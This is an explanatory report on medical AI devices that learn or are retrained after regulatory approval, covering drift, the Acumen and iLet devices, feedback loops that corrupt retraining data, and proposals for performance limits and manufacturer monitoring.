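# Medical AI that keeps learning after approval: how its performance can fall, and how limits and monitoring are meant to catch it

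## Which medical AI systems keep learning after approval

Medical AI systems are programs that turn data about a patient into a finding, a risk estimate or a suggested treatment. Some sort chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads the urgent ones first. Others predict which hospital patients will develop sepsis, or calculate a dose of insulin. Each relies on a model, a mathematical function whose output is determined by numbers called parameters. The developer sets these parameters by fitting the model to the records of past patients. The law treats such a program as a medical device. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it before sale; in the European Union a notified body, an organisation with official authority to certify products, usually does so. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025) reports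 an FDA total of 1,250 AI-enabled devices.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes a review process in which the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. AI devices may not meet that expectation, because a developer can refit a model whenever new data arrive, and a model can also refit itself. Few authorised devices refit themselves, so most evidence about medical AI after approval comes from models that do not change.

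### Who checks a change before it reaches a patient

A locked model gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer releases a new version. If the manufacturer never releases one, there are no changes to the model to check, because the version it tested and the regulator reviewed is used for every patient.

Some manufacturers release new versions at intervals. They gather recent cases, retrain the model in-house, test it and send it out, and the model is again locked until the next release. The FDA generally expects a further submission for such a change, often a new 510(k), an application showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This lets the FDA review the change before it reaches patients. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA instead reviews the planned changes along with the original device, and the manufacturer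 may later make them without a new application. The makers of Fibresolve, software for diagnosing the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, retrained it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original and do no worse than its predecessor in subgroups of patients. The company checked this itself, following the plan the FDA had reviewed.

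With continuous learning, a model changes its own parameters with new data while it is in clinical use, and nobody inspects the changed model before it produces its next output. The patient's protection therefore depends on limits that the manufacturer built in and the regulator accepted beforehand. A diagram by Koen Cobbaert in *Software as a Medical Device*, a handbook from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes this kind of model as changing "without explicit manufacturer or user interaction". A clinician may still be able to override the device or press an emergency stop, but the handbook's chapter *Artificial Intelligence* explicitly distinguishes this control over the device from control over the learning.

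Lee et al. (2026) separate near-real-time learning from periodic retraining because how often and how widely a model changes affects how feasible oversight is. Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand took a similar view in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the risk to patients is higher when a system continues to learn, and that the need for monitoring grows with that risk. This is their professional judgement, given without a supporting comparison of learning and locked systems.

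How far a change spreads also matters. Cobbaert's example of learning for one patient is a hypothetical program that sets the dose of a Parkinson's drug and keeps adjusting it as the disease advances. If the program learns something false from that patient's data, only that patient is affected. For learning at one hospital, he imagines a sepsis model. The hospital starts recording two more blood markers, procalcitonin and interleukin-6, and retrains its copy of the model to use them, following a protocol the manufacturer has written and validated. Someone on site examines the retrained copy before it goes into use and can return to the earlier one, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the device. Learning for all users changes the shared model that every customer runs, so something false learned from one patient's data would reach every hospital at once.

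### How to measure whether a model is any good

To tell whether a model has become worse, evaluators need a performance measure and, for each case, a reference label, the answer they treat as correct. The label may come from an expert reading, a test or the patient's outcome. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people have a scan, 100 of them have the disease, and a model flags some of the scans.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
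|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the scan | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 80 of 170, or 47%. It is low because healthy people far outnumber sick ones, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alarms.

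All three depend on a threshold. The model produces a score, and a person has chosen how high that score must be to raise a flag. A lower threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

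Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If a model assigns a 10% risk to each of 200 patients, about 20 of them should have the event. If 40 do, the model is badly calibrated. Its AUROC may still be excellent, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, and doubling everyone's risk doesn't change the ranking.

### Why a locked model can also get worse

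A locked model stays the same while the hospital around it changes. The fullest recent account of how this happens is *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*. It gives the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

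Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, or more precisely in P(X), how often each combination of inputs X occurs. For example, the population may age, or a hospital may buy a new scanner. The review cites de Vries and colleagues' retrospective evaluation of a breast-screening AI, in which a software update to the mammography machine slightly altered the images. The share of women due for recall tripled, even though the AI model had not changed.

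Concept drift is a change over time in how the inputs relate to the correct answer. Formally, it is a change in P(y|X), the probability of each answer y given the inputs X. When a guideline committee moves the blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes, a patient's correct label can change even though their blood sugar has not. Vaccination against COVID-19 had a similar effect on models that predict mortality, because it made the same infection less likely to kill.

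Rotalinti and colleagues add target drift, a change in P(y), the frequency of the condition, which they group with data drift. Suppose the disease in the table above became rarer, so that 20 people in 1,000 had it instead of 100, while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The model would then flag 16 sick people and 98 healthy ones. Its positive predictive value would fall from 47% to 14%, even though the model and its ability to tell sick from healthy had not changed.

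Their grouping differs in counting a manufacturer's decision to move the threshold as concept drift, which could cause confusion. Calling that decision an update is simpler, since neither the patients nor medical knowledge has changed.

Performance drift is a change over time in how well the model does its clinical task, whatever the cause. Data drift does not always produce it. A model may still rank patients correctly after the patient mix shifts, so that its AUROC stays steady. Even then, as Rotalinti and colleagues point out, the proportion of patients above a treatment threshold can change considerably, which changes how many receive treatment. The cause cannot be identified from a fall in performance alone, because changes in inputs, prevalence and definitions can all produce the same fall. Several of these changes often occur together, and the reviewers consider working out how much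 each contributes an open problem.

The review suggests that gradual drift, such as demographic change, typically takes five to ten years, while abrupt drift, such as that caused by a new guideline or machine, takes days or weeks. It recommends that assessors consider the speed and size of the drift alongside its cause and likely harm, since a small loss of sensitivity in an emergency triage tool may matter more than a large shift elsewhere.

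A locked model can fail when it is used at a new site, as well as when it gets older. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. It reached an AUROC of 0.848 on other X-rays from the same institution, 0.727 on those from Stanford and 0.645 on those from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. This was a research model, and the comparison is between places rather than dates, but the mechanism is the same in both cases, because the inputs no longer resemble the training data.

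It is less clear how often this kind of drift harms patients. The review describes ways it can happen but does not estimate how often any of them occurs, and one of its longer examples, a speech model for early Alzheimer's disease, is hypothetical. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* that image-reading models deteriorate until they are no longer reliable. But they acknowledge that many products have been on the market for only a few years and have not yet shown a critical decline.

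### How rare updating and learning are

Up to 2023, manufacturers seldom reported retraining their AI devices. Wu and colleagues took the FDA's list of AI devices, added later approvals up to July 2023, and linked each approval to an earlier one when the company had named its own earlier AI product, in the same product category, as the basis for comparison. Of the 416 distinct devices this gave, 101 had at least one update on record, and only six (1.4%) had a model that the maker said it had retrained on new data. The common statement that about 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices have learned from new data comes from this study. It refers to devices retrained by their manufacturers, not devices that learn continuously.

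Most of the other updates extended what the product could do. Fifty-five devices gained a new prediction task, such as detecting fractures in ankles and elbows as well as wrists, and 21 began accepting a new type of input. The summaries for the six retrained devices gave few details. One said only that the maker had used "a larger database", and just three gave any indication of how much data was used for retraining.

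This figure is probably a minimum, because another 22 devices had model changes that their summaries did not explain beyond phrases such as "additional algorithmic enhancements". If all 22 had involved retraining, the share would rise to 28 of 416, or about 7%, which is still low.

Later studies count devices that have permission to change under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which doesn't show how many have changed. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA cleared or approved in 2024 (16.7%) had a PCCP. A research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, covered in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, also found that most manufacturers went without one between 2023 and 2025. A plan may cover changes other than retraining, and a company may never use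 it. Plans also make retraining harder to count. Wu and colleagues found updates by looking for new submissions, which a PCCP allows a company to skip. Their 2% therefore describes the period before such plans were widely available, not the present rate.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low numbers to the cost of collecting and labelling data and to the stronger commercial appeal of new features. González and colleagues add that old training data may no longer be available for privacy reasons, and that no rule set when an update was due or who was responsible for noticing that one was needed. Manufacturers in Europe also faced long waits for audits. In July 2023, only seven of 35 notified bodies on one tracking list offered an audit within a year. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (2026) notes that an update may trigger a new conformity assessment,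 so manufacturers often prefer to sell a static model.

Wu and colleagues write that FDA-approved models are "locked" after approval. This fits their data for models that all users share, but it isn't true of a small group of devices that adapt to the individual patient.

### Acumen: fluid suggestions during surgery

The clearest example is Acumen Assisted Fluid Management, from the US company Edwards Lifesciences. The FDA authorised it in November 2020 through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. Innolitics' *Acumen Assisted Fluid Management (AFM) Software Feature*, a page in an online device database, reproduces the text of the agency's decision summary.

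During an operation, anaesthetists give fluid into a vein in measured amounts called boluses. In some patients a bolus raises stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart ejects with each beat, but in others it does little except add fluid. The Acumen software uses readings from a sensor on an arterial catheter to estimate how much the next bolus would raise stroke volume. If the estimate exceeds a target the clinician has chosen (10, 15 or 20%), the screen displays a suggestion to give fluid.

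Two models produce the estimate. One describes the general patient population and is fixed. The other is a log of the boluses this patient has received and the response to each, and it grows during the operation. At the start, when the log has few or no entries, the software relies mainly on the population model and may suggest a test bolus. Once the log shows that the patient did not respond in a given circulatory state, the software stops suggesting fluid in that state. Acumen is a modest example of continuous learning, because the population model does not change and one patient's data are not used in predictions for later patients.

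The software analyses only boluses of 100 to 500 mL given at 1 to 10 litres an hour. The clinician decides whether to give any fluid and sets a maximum total volume for the case. The software warns the user when the total comes within 500 mL of the maximum and again when it exceeds it. After the second warning, the user must raise the maximum or end the session. The total can still exceed the maximum, as in the labelling's example, where it has reached 2,100 mL against a maximum of 2,000 mL.

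The log's quality depends on staff, who type in the volume of each bolus and mark its start and end. The labelling tells them to discard any bolus that coincided with a confounding event, such as bleeding or a change in the patient's position. Edwards simulated errors in the typed volumes and found that the errors seldom produced a new recommendation but more often suppressed one.

The company's trial had no control group. Among the 307 patients analyzed, 66% of recommended boluses produced the desired rise, against a pre-set benchmark of 30%. However, clinicians declined or discarded about half of the recommendations, and the rate could be as low as 37% if each declined recommendation counted as a failure. The trial measured the whole system, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the learning.

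Edwards has also made an ordinary update to Acumen, adding a second algorithm that re-examines each fluid prompt and can reclassify it. The core algorithm stayed the same, and the update needed a new 510(k), which the FDA (2024) cleared. The log changes with every analysed bolus without any regulator reviewing it.

### iLet: automatic insulin dosing

The iLet Dosing Decision Software, from the US company Beta Bionics, is a second case. The FDA (2023) cleared it for people with type 1 diabetes aged six or older. Every five minutes it takes a reading from a glucose sensor on the body, calculates an insulin dose and commands a pump to deliver it, without a clinician approving each dose.

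iLet starts from body weight alone, whereas comparable systems need settings such as background insulin rates and the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate. Three controllers then adapt to the user, one each for basal insulin (the steady background supply), corrections when glucose is high, and meals. Instead of counting carbohydrates, the user only announces a meal as usual, more than usual or less than usual. The FDA said in its public announcement that the algorithm "learns over time" to respond to the person's needs. The clearance document uses the phrase "lifelong adaptive learning", so the adaptation has no planned end, unlike Acumen's log, which is used for a single operation.

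What changes, then, is how much insulin the controllers give this user in a given situation. The limits on the output do not move with it:

- Basal insulin stays between 0 and 11.5 units an hour.
- A meal dose cannot exceed 24 units, and no single dose can exceed 30.
- An automatic correction stops at 3 units when it responds to the continuous sensor, or 6 when the sensor is offline and the user enters a finger-prick reading.
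- The glucose target is 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL.

These caps on single doses and rates prevent one enormous bolus, but a controller that had adapted badly could still give somewhat too much insulin, hour after hour, without reaching any of them. The main evidence that this does not happen routinely is a randomised trial at 16 US sites, in which 440 adults and children used either iLet or their usual care for 13 weeks, a short time for a device that is meant to keep adapting for life.

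Both devices limit what they learn to one patient. iLet is cleared for single-patient use, and Acumen starts each new patient with the same population model. They show that the FDA will authorise adaptation within fixed bounds, but neither is an example of a shared model that updates itself from one patient to the next.

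## How learning after deployment can make a system worse

To refit a model, the software compares the model's outputs on a batch of recent cases with the reference labels, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Later patients benefit only if they resemble the patients in that batch and the labels are right.

Most experiments on this subject replay old hospital records and retrain a model at intervals. They test how learning affects a model under stated assumptions, but they do not study devices that learn continuously in clinical use.

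### Forgetting earlier patients and scanners

A neural network uses the same parameters for every patient. An update based only on recent cases does not account for errors it causes on other kinds of case. It can therefore change parameters to suit the majority and make the network worse at handling a rare disease or images from an older scanner. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. As Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) point out in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical AI degrades, the loss also affects future patients, since some will resemble the cases the model no longer handles well.

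Suppose a hospital group takes 95% of its scans on new machines and 5% on an old one. A model's sensitivity, the share of patients with a disease that it detects, is 80% on both types of machine. After the model is updated on last month's scans, its sensitivity rises to 86% on the new machines but falls to 40% on the old one. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, it now detects 817 of the 950 scanned on new machines and 20 of the 50 scanned on the old one. Overall sensitivity has risen to 83.7%, so a manager who looks only at the total sees an improvement. To detect the loss, someone has to keep a fixed set of earlier cases, run each new version on it, and check the results separately for each scanner and patient group.

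The size of this risk in clinical products is hard to judge. In *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026), Al-Horani and Tadesse call forgetting a documented barrier to using continually learning imaging models across hospitals. Their example is a model that forgets rare tumour patterns after retraining, but they name no product or hospital and give no count of missed tumours. Guan and colleagues describe a related change in GPT-4, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When researchers repeated questions from a radiology training exam several months later, GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Guan and colleagues suggest that tuning for other goals may have caused the change. The figure does not measure forgetting, however, because a different answer is not always worse and a language model's answers can vary from run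 to run.

One remedy is rehearsal, in which the developer mixes old cases into each update so that the model is again penalised for errors on them. Other methods freeze some parameters or penalise large changes from their earlier values. These methods can make a model slower to adapt. Rehearsal also needs the old records, which privacy rules may have forced the manufacturer to delete. Old records are not always useful, either. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on older hospital data predicted worse than those trained on recent data, because clinical practice had changed.

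### Wrong, late and missing labels

A model learns from its labels, including the mistakes in them. Random mistakes usually do less harm than mistakes that follow a pattern, because the model can learn the pattern.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues tested whether software can find bad labels before a model learns from them. They used two non-medical data sets, on income and credit risk. In one version they corrupted labels at random, and in another they let the model's own false alarms overwrite the correct labels. On the income data, all three detection methods found random errors more often than chance would. The errors that came from the model were harder to find, and on the credit data no method found them more often than chance would.

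A system can learn the wrong risk if it learns from cases before their outcomes are known. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die within 30 days of admission, 60 of them in the first ten days. If the software reads each record on day ten, it labels the other 40 as survivors and learns a risk of 6% instead of 10%. Someone can detect the error by rereading the records a month later and checking whether any labels have changed. Waiting 30 days before labeling removes the error, but then the model always learns from cases that are at least a month old.

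Hospitals also check some patients more thoroughly than others. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the model flags 170 people and misses 20 of the 100 who have the disease. If only flagged patients get a confirmatory test and the record counts everyone else as healthy, the new training labels show 80 people with the disease, all of whom the model flagged. Its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 80%, and retraining on these labels trains it to classify the 20 people it missed as healthy.

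*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on predictions that alter their own data, uses "model feedback loop" to describe cases where decisions based on earlier predictions determine the later training or validation data. To expose the error, the hospital has to test some of the patients the model did not flag. In this example, about 2.4% of those patients have the disease, so a random sample of 100 would include only two or three with it.

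An expert's reading is a weaker check if the expert has already seen the model's answer. Adam and colleagues recommend recording a clinician's opinion before the prediction appears and again right after, then leaving cases with unreliable predictions out of the update. They think hospitals could do this without disrupting work only for a random fraction of patients. Anyone able to tamper with the training data could also plant errors that follow a pattern.

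### Fitting noise in small local samples

A single hospital may see few cases of any one serious condition, and a small batch of cases contains coincidences. If a ward records 47 measurements per patient and none is related to the outcome, about two will still appear related at the conventional 5% significance level. A model with many parameters can fit such coincidences closely, which is called overfitting. Its performance then rises on the cases in the update and falls on other patients, even at the same hospital.

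The sign is a gap between those two results, but a small hospital may have too few cases to measure it. If 20 patients in a test set have the disease and the model finds 16, the measured sensitivity is 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, which is wide enough that a harmful update could easily go unnoticed.

Adam and colleagues (2022) offer some evidence of how the amount of data affects which model performs best. They predicted deaths in intensive care using about 31,000 patient records from Boston. They first trained the models on data from 1996 to 1998, then updated them year by year. One model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements to estimate risk. The others were neural networks of increasing size, the largest with four hidden layers. The logistic regression did best at first, when data were scarce. The largest network overtook it once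 enough records had accumulated, but only while the labels were clean.

When the labels contained the model's own errors, the larger networks deteriorated much faster, at least when the initial rate of false alarms was high. Two standard techniques substantially reduced the deterioration: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Both make it harder for the network to fit the quirks of individual cases. The experiment used a large research database, so it doesn't show how many cases a small hospital would need to adapt a model safely.

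Al-Horani and Tadesse propose a minimum of 5,000 patient encounters for retraining, but they report no experiment to support that number. The number of cases also matters, because if the condition affects 2% of patients, 5,000 encounters contain only 100 cases.

### When treatment hides the risk

Correct predictions can also corrupt training data. Suppose a model flags 160 ward patients and correctly estimates that they have a 50% risk of deteriorating without extra treatment. Staff treat all 160, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 expected events, so the hospital's record shows 40 events, a rate of 25%.

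If the software retrains the model on this record alone, the model estimates the risk for such patients at 25%. The hospital's alert threshold is 30%, so the retrained model stops flagging them. Among the next 160 similar patients, nobody receives the extra treatment and 80 deteriorate, 40 more than under the old model. A further update on those patients would restore the 50% estimate and the alerts, and the cycle could repeat.

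Keeping older data slows this process but does not stop it. Suppose the original training data held 160 similar patients with 80 events, and each update adds 160 treated patients with 40 events.

| Updates | Patients in the data | Recorded events | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 80 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 320 | 120 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 480 | 160 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 640 | 200 | 31.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 240 | 30.0% |
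| 5 | 960 | 280 | 29.2% |

The alerts stop after the fifth update. In general, if patients have an untreated risk r and the alerts lead staff to prevent a share e of the events, the recorded risk is r × (1 − e). In this example, r and e are both 0.5, so the recorded risk is 25%. The better the treatment works, the more the recorded risk understates the untreated risk.

A risk score that guides treatment also influences patients' outcomes, so a new score fitted to those outcomes will be badly calibrated if it replaces the old one. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analysed this problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*.

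### Simulated retraining in intensive care

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the effect using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. For the retraining experiment, they divided the records into ten equal periods, trained a model to predict death on one period, and applied it to the next. They changed some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as though treatment had worked. They then retrained the model with the altered records and repeated the process.

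The effective intervention rate is the share of correct alerts that prevented the outcome. In the 160-patient example, it is 0.5 because treatment prevents 40 of the 80 events. The simulations used rates from 0 to 0.75.

After each update, the researchers reset the threshold so that the model would still catch 90% of deaths. With sensitivity fixed, a loss of performance shows up as more false alarms. The model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Their earlier preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports that specificity in the Boston data fell from 0.44 to 0.27 at an effective intervention rate of only 0.05. Among 1,000 patients who survive, that would mean 170 more false alarms. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The losses levelled off after two or three rounds, and the retrained models tended to underestimate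 risk, as in the worked example.

This is a large loss when treatment prevents only one correctly predicted death in 20, and prevented deaths may not explain all of it. The simulation also assumed that 1% of patients the model correctly rated as low risk came to harm through neglect. If one admission in ten ends in death, this assumption changes about as many labels as preventing one in 20 of the correctly predicted deaths. It also adds deaths among patients who look healthy. A model that must still catch 90% of deaths may then need a much lower threshold, which produces more false alarms.

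Using one model can also make a different model, trained later, perform worse. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a separate model to predict death. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 were linked to kidney injury. At an effective intervention rate of 0.5, 185 of those deaths were recorded as survivals because the kidney injury had been prevented. The new model's specificity was 0.54, compared with 0.63 when it was trained on unaltered records. A developer who trains a new model on hospital data may therefore need to know which other models staff were using when the data were recorded.

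### How strong the effect is on a real ward

These simulations depend on how often a real alert prevents the event. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) examined this in a research poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, using CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them, and agreement was associated with later clinical action.

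An effective intervention rate of 0.1 best matched what the team observed. They then tested the effect of retraining without putting the retrained versions into use. CHARTwatch's AUROC fell by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the losses added up over time.

At a rate of 0.1, the 160 flagged patients in the worked example would have 72 recorded events, a risk of 45%, and the model would keep flagging them. Patients closer to the threshold could still lose their alert. For example, an untreated risk of 32% would appear as 28.8%. The Toronto result makes a sudden collapse seem less likely for this model, but the long-term effect is still uncertain. Vaid and colleagues found that losses levelled off, while the Toronto team found that they accumulated. A series of small losses can matter even if each update looks acceptable on its own.

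An unchanged model also looks worse when staff prevent the events it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure stays up, and the predicted risk appears to have been too high. In simulations for *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured AUROC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's true predictive ability had not changed. A hospital that mistakes this fall for drift may retrain a working model on outcomes altered by treatment and make it worse.

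A steady AUROC does not guarantee that a model is safe. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can keep ranking patients well while its use harms them, and that a fall in AUROC may indicate a benefit. Evaluators cannot tell a failing model from a successful one by recorded outcomes alone. They also need to know what treatment patients received and what would probably have happened without it.

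### False alarms that come true

Feedback can also reinforce a model's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. Staff believe it and replace treatment with palliative care, and the patient dies. The record appears to confirm the prediction, so the next update makes the model more likely to predict death for similar patients.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using 31,269 records from the same Boston hospital. When the model falsely predicted a death and the simulated clinician accepted the prediction, the researchers changed the patient's label from survival to death. One experiment began with a false positive rate of 20%, so the model wrongly predicted death for a fifth of the patients who would have survived. That rate kept rising with further updates, but AUROC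 stayed level because the model's ranking of patients hardly changed.

In practice, evaluators would have trouble seeing the problem because the labels they used to judge the model would also contain its errors. The model may even appear to improve, according to the 2022 study. Running it in shadow mode, where it processes live cases but clinicians don't see its output, would not reveal the feedback loop, because hidden predictions do not change treatment.

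In the 2020 study, how fast the false positive rate rose depended considerably on how the model was updated. It rose fastest when the model took a single learning step on the newest batch alone, the method closest to continuous learning. Refitting on only the past year's data was also among the worst methods, although an earlier study had recommended it because it adapted quickly after the hospital changed its electronic record system. Refitting on all the data, including the original training set, was among the methods that slowed the rise most.

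Keeping old data in the training set dilutes the errors. If 900 of 1,000 patients would survive, a false positive rate of 20% would wrongly label 180 of them as deaths, or 18% of the batch. Adding 1,000 clean records from before deployment would halve that share to 9%. The 2022 study found a similar pattern in the income data. Frequent updates did no significant extra harm if the developer kept all earlier data, but they did more damage if old records were dropped.

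The scenario is also extreme. Adding the 180 false deaths to the 100 patients who would have died anyway would raise mortality in the batch from 10% to 28%, which a hospital would probably notice. Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case. In further tests, simulated clinicians followed the model between 50% and 90% of the time, and the false positive rate rose more slowly. Vaid and colleagues criticised earlier work on feedback loops for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid adherence to wrong predictions.

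### Removing the model's influence from its training data

One response is to leave out cases that the model may have affected. In both of Adam and colleagues' studies, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked best among the practical methods they compared. This suits a feedback loop in which false alarms create false deaths. In the 160-patient example, however, it would remove all the high-risk patients from the new data. In their 2022 study, Adam and colleagues exclude correct predictions that prevent an outcome and say these need different methods.

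The Toronto team tried removing flagged patients who had no event, since treatment might have saved them, and concluded that this may help. Removing all such patients from the 160 would leave 40, all of whom deteriorated, so the apparent risk would be 100%. The method can therefore replace an underestimate of risk with an overestimate, depending on how many of the removed patients would have stayed well without treatment.

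Another option is to give the model a record of whether staff acted on each alert. Suppose they treated only 80 of the 160 patients, chosen at random. The treated half would have 20 events and the untreated half 40, so the model could learn a risk of 25% with treatment and 50% without it. But clinicians do not choose at random. They may leave the healthiest-looking patients untreated, and then the model will underestimate the risk without treatment. If they treat everyone, the new data contain no untreated patients to learn from.

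In their preprint, Vaid and colleagues tested both exclusion and recording. These mostly restored the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary measure of how well the model picks out patients who have the event, but not the lost specificity. The researchers still strongly recommend that hospitals track how and when staff act on predictions, and they criticise the common "fire-and-forget" approach to installing models. iLet has an advantage here because it sets each insulin dose itself and can relate later glucose readings to that dose. A ward model needs staff or other software to supply the equivalent record.

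This form of feedback mainly affects models that predict future events. Vaid and colleagues point out that treatment cannot change a diagnosis that was already true when staff collected the data. For example, treating a fracture does not change whether it was present on yesterday's X-ray. Forgetting and faulty labels are therefore likely to be greater concerns for models that read images. However, the care prompted by these models' findings can still distort the data for a later model that predicts outcomes.

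### A model that never learns also decays

Keeping a model locked avoids these failures but leaves it exposed to drift. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues used data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather to describe how models lose quality in the time after their last training. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predicted death in hospital remained effective for more than a year and then gradually declined. They also cite a study of acute kidney injury models. After nine years, those models still ranked patients well, but their calibration had worsened.

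*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared leaving a model unchanged with retraining it regularly. The researchers trained the model on emergency-department data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on data from the next six years. Its average AUROC was 0.875 when they left it unchanged and 0.893 when they retrained it every six months. Retraining every three months brought no further gain (0.892). The unchanged model's AUROC was higher than in its training period, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022.

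Because this was a simulation, the predictions did not influence who was admitted, so they could not feed back into the labels. In a 2020 study, Adam and colleagues compared models with and without this feedback on the same intensive-care data. Without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one left unchanged since 1997, but with feedback, the unchanged model did better. Whether to keep updating a model therefore depends on how quickly medical practice changes and how strongly the model's predictions alter the outcomes it later learns from.

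The available figures do not clearly favour either policy. Half-yearly retraining raised AUROC by about 2% in the emergency-department simulation, while feedback lowered CHARTwatch's performance by up to about 2% at each retraining. These figures come from different tasks at different hospitals, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that the benefit and the harm can be similar in size.

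Hospitals have little established practice to follow when updating models. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found signs that models already in clinical use may lack an updating strategy. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that researchers have focused on building new models and have not developed a systematic science of retraining them.

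## Who proposed performance limits and connection to the manufacturer, and why

Standards bodies, engineers and regulators have proposed two safeguards for devices that learn. A lower performance limit is a minimum value, such as a sensitivity of 85%, below which nobody may use the device in its current state. With connected monitoring, the device in the clinic sends performance data to its manufacturer, who can act on them. The main proposals appeared between 2019 and 2026, and all those from 2021 on include some kind of limit. None of the main proposals requires a device to be connected to its manufacturer in order to learn.

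### One tested version, many untested ones

The case for both safeguards starts from the fact that a regulator or notified body judges a device on the manufacturer's tests of one version of its model. Prinz, Schreitmüller and Handorn (2023), in *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine*, explain that European certification usually applies to a defined technical state of the software. They wrote the paper for the German Society for Biomedical Engineering, part of the engineering association VDE. They cite an alliance of German notified bodies, which said in 2022 that its members could in principle certify software that had finished learning, but not software that kept learning in the field, because they need a fixed version to verify and validate.

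Continuous learning produces versions that nobody has tested. If 40 hospitals each run a copy that updates itself once a week, they will use 2,080 new versions in a year. The approval evidence may still apply well to these versions, especially if the updates were small and the patients similar. But the evidence alone cannot show whether it does, because the manufacturer gathered it before any of those versions existed.

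Someone therefore has to measure how the device performs in use, and fairly quickly. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, a 2021 viewpoint article by Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues, argues that manufacturers' usual clinical follow-up is too slow. It typically takes months or years after a change to produce data on enough patients. With weekly updates, a result that arrives after six months describes a version that is 26 updates old. Checking the code more carefully does not help much either, because well-written and well-documented software can still contain a model that performs badly.

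One reason for the manufacturer to do the measuring is that it can combine data from many hospitals. A single hospital sees the device's outputs and often learns what happened to the patients, but it may have too few cases to notice a change. Suppose a stroke tool detects 90% of blocked brain arteries, and a hospital sees 20 such patients a month. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the expected number of missed patients rises from two to four a month. But an unchanged tool would still miss four or more in about 13% of months, so one such month is weak evidence of a change. A manufacturer receiving data from 40 such hospitals would see monthly misses rise from about 80 to about 160, far more than chance could plausibly explain.

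Pooling works because the hospitals run the same model. If each copy learns separately, the combined figure can look good while one copy fails. The manufacturer then has to check each copy individually, with as little data as each hospital had.

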